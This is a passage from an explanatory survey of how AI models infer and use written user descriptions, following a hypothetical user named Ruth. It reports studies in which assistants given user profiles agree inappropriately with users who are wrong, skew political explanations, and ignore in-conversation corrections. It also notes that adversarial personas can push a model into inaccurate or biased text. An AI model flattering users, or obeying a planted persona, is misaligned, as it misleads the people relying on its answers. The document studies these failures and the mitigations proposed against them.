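Ruth can easily spot a mistake about her job. It is harder for her to tell whether "prefers short answers" is wrong, because she did choose several short answers. Vague descriptions are harder still to judge, because people tend to accept general statements as accurate accounts of themselves (the Barnum effect). A user's approval is also a poor guide to how well a description works. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation that found only a weak correlation between how well users thought a written profile represented them and how well the recommendations performed.

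Showing users the evidence for a description could help them check whether it is true. Monteiro and colleagues' tool links each inference to the messages behind it. If Ruth could see that "prefers short answers" came from her choice about heat pumps, she might remember that the jargon had put her off.

Some users want to edit what an assistant has concluded about them. One participant in the same study wanted to tell ChatGPT that its inference was wrong, because "I only asked you one time". In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one user asked for "a correction mechanism" and another thought that users should edit the memory themselves. A third could not stop a model from applying an old coding requirement and had to start again in a new environment.

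Users who want to correct an assistant may not do so regularly. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the work with FENCE, a system that lets users choose categories of information to keep out of memory. The 15 people who tested it found this more usable than removing items afterwards. But such a rule keeps whole conversations out of memory, so it cannot replace "prefers short answers" with a better explanation of Ruth's choices.

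Even when Ruth edits the description, the change may not affect the output. *CLEAR* (2026) studies this problem in a recommender system with an editable profile. If a user adds an interest in jazz, the system has to find jazz items, rank them highly enough and give them a place on the page. In a randomised test, all three steps contributed to whether users' additions took effect. *TEARS* (2024) proposes testing recommenders with simulated edits, including corrections of both large and minor inaccuracies. Researchers could test assistants in the same way.

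Other material in a language model's prompt can work against a user's edit to the description. If Ruth deletes "prefers short answers" from a SynthesizeMe prompt, the demonstrations still include the short answers she chose. If the system later writes a new persona from the same choices, the deleted line may return. *CLEAR* addresses this by giving a user's explicit edits priority over inferred interests.

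Correcting an assistant in conversation may not work either. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed people who use AI companions. One had asked for an iced drink to cool down, and in the next turn the companion reminded them not to have anything cold, because of a stored preference. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, the five models that added inferences to memory fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of those inferences over eight rounds of conversation. But the pilot used only two invented users, and the models had instructions to preserve earlier entries.

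### Asking instead of inferring

A system could avoid some of these mistakes by asking Ruth why she chose the short answer about heat pumps. Suppose it considers four explanations equally likely: she wanted brevity, disliked the bullet points, disliked the jargon or noticed a factual mistake. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it asks whether she noticed a mistake, a yes leaves one explanation and a no leaves three, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. Asking whether her reason was either the length or the layout is better, because a yes or a no would leave two explanations, or 1 bit of uncertainty.

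Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, automate this calculation. A language model proposes eight questions, and the program asks

q* = arg min over q of E_a[ H(x | q, a) ].

Here x is what the user wants, a is the user's answer to question q, and H is the uncertainty that remains after the answer. In the experiments, GPT-4 played a shopper who wanted one of ten similar products and answered yes-or-no questions. The method did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing. Three yes-or-no answers can divide ten products into at most eight groups, so even perfect questions would find the right product only 80% of the time.

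Tastes are harder to identify than products. The method treats each answer as either consistent or inconsistent with a product, so one wrong answer permanently eliminates the right product. If Ruth answered each question correctly 90% of the time, the true explanation would remain after four questions only 66% of the time. Using probabilities between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example with brief and thorough prototypes, would allow for such errors. The simulated shopper also had an exact target, whereas real users may not know exactly what they want.

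A simpler approach, often called generative elicitation, is to prompt a language model to interview the user without calculating which question is best. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite work by Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas (2023) that found this approach useful on various tasks. But in Piriyakulkij and colleagues' experiments, it yielded less information from the first three questions than their own method did.

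### When words and choices disagree

Asking questions works only if people can describe what they prefer. Ryan and colleagues doubt that they always can, and give this as a reason for inferring preferences from choices. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. Ruth might say that she wants thorough answers but usually choose short ones. She may be wrong about her taste, or she may want thorough answers but find the long ones badly written.

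This also complicates the PRISM check, which compared personas based on people's choices with what those people had said they wanted. Ryan and colleagues treat the statements as the truth, but a persona that doesn't match them may be false or may describe something the user did not notice or mention.

Neither users' own instructions nor inferred personas are clearly better for prediction. In the small PRISM test in *P-GenRM*, the two led to almost the same accuracy, and combining several kinds of information did slightly better. A description could therefore include both kinds of evidence and identify the source of each, for example "says she wants thorough answers, but chose the shorter one four times out of five".

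Ruth might change the description to "prefers thorough answers" but keep choosing short ones. It seems reasonable for the system to follow her edit and ask her about the conflict, even if following the edit lowers its pairwise accuracy. A developer who looked only at that number would conclude that she had made the description worse, but her choices fit several explanations, while her edit is a direct request for a certain kind of answer.

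As Piriyakulkij and colleagues note, a system can also ask whether a particular example is good or bad, so Ruth would not have to explain her taste in words. It could show her a long answer in everyday words and a short one full of technical terms. If she repeatedly chose the long, plain answer in such pairs, that would be strong evidence against "prefers short answers", even if she could not say why.

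## Effects on accuracy, safety and privacy

An accurate description of a user can still make a model's answers worse. If the description says that the user likes people to agree with them, a model that follows it may agree when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

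### How a preference becomes a reason to agree

A written description can make later answers less accurate if it misstates why the user preferred an earlier one. Suppose Ruth says that heat pumps work in freezing weather and picks an answer that confirms this over one that hedges. She may have picked it because it was correct, but a model given only her choice could write that she "appreciates answers that support her views". If she later claims that heat pumps use no electricity, that description could lead the model answering her to play down the correction.

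Real preference data contain many ambiguous choices of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is probably a preference for correct answers. However, it was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For the same kind of claim, the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. A description based on an Arena user's choices could therefore be right that the user likes validation, and a method that exploited this preference would score higher on pairwise accuracy.

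Even a small influence from the description can matter, but the harm depends heavily on how likely the model was to correct the user without it. Suppose the log-odds that a model corrects Ruth instead of agreeing with her are 2, so that it agrees 12% of the time. If the description lowers the log-odds by 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. If the log-odds start at 5, the same reduction raises the rate of agreement only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

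Including a user's political leaning in a persona can distort an answer even if every statement in the answer is true. If a persona describes a user as conservative and the user asks about tax policy, the model may pick a policy the user would like, lead with the evidence for it and leave out the best objection. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries this risk, since a user who asks for information that fits an existing view will get an answer that confirms it.

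LLM judges can also encourage sycophancy during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then used GRPO, the algorithm behind POPI, to train a small Llama model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. However, the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

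When judges in personalisation studies decide which answer better suits a user who values support, they may favour the one that agrees more with the user. Some of a method's win rate could therefore come from increased agreement, and readers could not tell this from the win rate alone.

### Answers with and without a profile

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected the chatbot conversations of 38 US college students, who made an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often the models' answers were sycophantic without context, and the change in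 percentage points when the models read a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

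The changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics.

For three of the models, a short profile did far more damage than the conversations it summarised. Part of the reason may be that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suspect mattered more than the information about the student. Some of the conversations' effect also did not come from personal information, since unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

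Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with better controls. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement, compared with sending the message alone.

| What the model read before the message | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's one-paragraph profile | +7.0 |
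| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.5 |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions | +2.4 |
| Conversations by this user or another, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Science and coding questions, no profile | −1.5 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Some of the variation in the increases is probably due to these different starting rates, because the same shift in log-odds changes a rate near 50% by more points than a rate near zero. The increase was about the same for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9).

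The result for another user's profile suggests that the profile's content matters, not just its presence. But the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so the right profile may also have made a doubtful claim more believable, as when a nurse makes a questionable statement about medicine. Some of the extra agreement could therefore be misplaced trust rather than sycophancy. The 7 points also come from a stress test in which every message invites agreement, so they don't measure how often ordinary users are affected.

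In both studies, a short profile generally increased sycophancy more than a long history did. Summarising may explain the difference, because a profile puts what might please the user into a few prominent sentences. Neither study gave a model a learned user embedding, so the results do not show whether one would increase sycophancy less.

When a model accurately understands a user's politics, its explanations can match them more closely, which is a form of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate explanations of ten US policy topics, written by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini with and without access to the student's conversations. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the student's politics. But the match was about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model understood the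 student's politics very accurately than when it did not understand them at all.

*OP-Bench* (2026) describes a kind of sycophancy that only a system with a memory can show. The user refers to something they never told the assistant, and the assistant goes along with it. If Ruth says "as I told you, my boiler is electric", a system with a written memory can look for that statement in its records, but a system that stores a vector can't check a particular fact this way.

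### Safety and reasoning

Training on personal preferences can also damage abilities unrelated to the user, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on users' preferences and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows its accuracy on the users' preferences and on two parts of RewardBench. P-SOUPS is a set of simulated users with directly opposed tastes in expertise, detail and style.

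| Reward model | PersonalLLM: preferences | Safety | Reasoning | P-SOUPS: preferences | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62% | 92% | 84% | 51% | 92% | 84% |
| One model for all users | 73% | 83% | 75% | 49% | 70% | 58% |
| One model that reads a user ID | 72% | 83% | 75% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| A separate model for each user | 77% | 88% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 77% |

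Dong and colleagues conclude that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, but in their results much of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning on these datasets, especially when the choices contradict each other. The single model trained for all users, which is not personalised, lost more on safety and reasoning than the separate models trained for each user. The model that reads a user ID lost about as much, but its accuracy on P-SOUPS was no better than guessing, so it had not learned to personalise there. The separate models still lost 4 to 10 points on safety, though they lost nothing on a third dataset, of Reddit summaries.

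A description in a frozen model's prompt cannot cause this kind of damage, but it can still lower accuracy while it is there. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from standard tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, rewritten in a conversational style. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking, but accuracy fell when the prompt included personal information, and it fell most when that information was a profile.

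A generator trained to follow descriptions may also follow bad ones. Balepur and colleagues found that their DPO-trained model treats every persona as harmless and makes mistakes with adversarial, irrelevant and sensitive ones. This is unsurprising, since the training never required the model to ignore a persona. The researchers warn that someone could write a persona to make the model produce inaccurate or biased text. They give examples but no failure rates, so it is unclear how often the model fails in this way or whether the training made the problem worse.

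### Stereotypes and misplaced preferences

A written persona can turn a weak guess about someone into a statement of fact. Suppose that 20% of all users are over 65, but 30% of those who choose the plain heat-pump answer are. Ruth's choice of that answer is some evidence that she is over 65, but a persona that describes her that way has a 70% chance of being wrong. The generator may then apply its associations with older people to her questions about exercise or investing. A Bayesian method would keep the 30% probability, which a written sentence usually omits. A learned vector can also encode the same guess if people of one age group tend to choose alike, and nobody will see it there.

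Balepur and colleagues tried to limit stereotyping by having the model infer needs and interests instead of attributes such as race. They saw no protected attributes in the personas it wrote, but a model given one of these personas may still infer the user's group from their interests.

Wang and colleagues measure whether a model withholds useful suggestions from particular groups. They combined 50 invented people with 100 open-ended requests for advice, pooled all the suggestions that models made and marked which ones would be useful to each person. For a suggestion c and an attribute a, the attribute exclusion rate is

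AER = P(c is useful but missing | person has a) − P(c is useful but missing | person does not have a).

For example, if a useful suggestion to ask for a pay rise is missing for 60% of the women and 35% of everyone else, the rate is the difference, 0.25. Wang and colleagues interpret a high rate as evidence that the attribute causes the omission. This interpretation is too strong because the invented people differ in several ways at once. If the women in the sample also have lower incomes, income could explain the gap. Changing only the gender in each profile and asking the model again would be a better test.

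Averaged over the 13 models, profiles and memories worsened the scores for irrelevant personalisation by 45.9%, for narrowing by 41.7% and for sycophancy by 61.7%. These percentages are changes in scores, not the share of answers affected. Personalisation is meant to narrow answers to some extent, so the researchers also checked whether an omitted option would have been useful to that person. They deliberately added past conversations close to the topic of each question to make the models more likely to use them, so the problem is probably less severe in everyday use.

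Models also overuse preferences unrelated to demographics, as they did in most of the PairPref tests. Ruth, for example, could ask for a full tenancy agreement and get a four-sentence answer.

### What a description gives away

A profile can reveal things that the user never said. When Jain and colleagues asked models to guess the students' politics from two weeks of mostly everyday queries, GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. If a description includes such a guess, anyone with access can read in one line what was only implicit in a long history.

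If Ruth's assistant runs on another company's model, the developer sends her description to that company with every question. At 20 questions a day, that is 7,300 times a year. The model may also repeat parts of the description in its answers. Wang and colleagues count health details among the personal information that models include in answers where it doesn't belong. If Ruth forwards such an answer to a coworker, the coworker sees those details too. Demonstrations can expose even more, because they contain her past questions in full.

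Some numerical methods avoid this. With LoRe, the developer can use its own computers to choose among finished answers, so the company that runs the generator receives Ruth's question but no record of her tastes.

Storing preferences as numbers does not make them anonymous, however. Anyone who has both Ruth's vector and the reward model can score pairs of answers about religion, politics or health and see which answer in each pair scores higher. The vector can also identify her. Singling out one person among a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits of information, and ten two-byte weights can hold up to 160 bits. A POPI summary that only sorted people into ELIX's five levels would contain at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If a million users were spread evenly over the levels, the summary would leave 200,000 candidates.

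How much a representation reveals about a user therefore depends on how specific it is, as well as on whether people can read it. This puts privacy in conflict with personalisation. The personas that suited strangers almost as well as their own users are too vague to describe those users well, but they also reveal little about them.

Ruth can find and delete a single line in a written description. She can delete a whole vector just as easily, but she cannot remove one sensitive inference from it and keep the rest. In both cases, the developer must also delete her stored choices. It is harder to remove a user's influence from shared models such as LoRe's reward functions and POPI's summary writer, which learn from many users. Deleting one user's record does not undo what the model learned from it. Even SynthesizeMe, which trains no weights, may retain traces of other people's data in its tuned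 instruction.

### Limits on what to personalise

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to withhold the user's profile when a question calls for facts or honest disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this, along with summarising profiles differently, but they did not test withholding the profile. Based on their results, a system that recognised 90% of the messages that needed correction, and withheld the profile for those, would reduce the average increase in inappropriate agreement from 7.0 points to 0.7, assuming the profile had its usual effect on the rest.

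Such a gate may be difficult to build, because it has to detect that a question needs correction before the model answers it. Wang and colleagues used a router that decided from the question whether to look up the user's memories, and retrieved memories still made the results worse. A strict gate would also block information that a factual answer needs. For example, the safe dose of a medicine may differ for someone who is pregnant.

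Another approach is to filter the personas. Balepur and colleagues propose three safeguards as future work:

- collecting unwanted personas and using them to teach the model when to abstain
- adding a system prompt that lets the model ignore harmful requests
- flagging potentially harmful personas before the model reads them

A filter that reads only the persona would catch "wants help deceiving people" but probably not "appreciates encouragement", which looks harmless but may do more to promote sycophancy. The same line can also be useful for one question and harmful for another. Teaching the model when to ignore the persona handles this better, because the model reads the persona and the question together, but it requires training examples in which an otherwise reasonable persona should be ignored. A system prompt instruction may not be enough, since the models in the PairPref results overused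 memories despite being told to consider relevance.

As a fallback for when a persona fails the filter, Balepur and colleagues tried giving every user the same persona, based on the words most typical of personas for preferred answers. This did better than using no persona on their combined measure of personalisation and quality for BeaverTails and Mnemonic, but did not help on Anthropic HHH.

A developer could also separate style from factual content. The model would first answer Ruth's question without seeing her description. A second call would instruct it to rewrite the answer in everyday words without changing the claims. The prompt in *ReLay* applies a similar rule to medical summaries. Jain and colleagues suggest a related check, where the system compares its personalised answer with one written without context and offers another perspective if the personalised answer has become too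 agreeable. They did not test this check, which would require generating an extra answer.

The main objection is that style and content are hard to separate. To shorten an answer, the rewriting model has to leave something out, and that may be the sentence that tells Ruth she is wrong. It could also soften a correction so much that she misses it. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme, omitting relevant concerns can count as sycophancy. A developer would therefore need to check that the rewritten answer keeps every important claim and warning from the original.

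Written descriptions have a practical advantage over a single vector representing the user, because a developer can sort their lines by purpose. The developer can send "Likes everyday words" to the rewriting step for every question, but leave out the user's politics unless the user asks for them to be considered. A vector may mix these two kinds of information. Developers can test either representation by asking a factual question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user, once with the user's information, once with a stranger's and once with none. If the facts in the answer change, the personalisation has gone too far.
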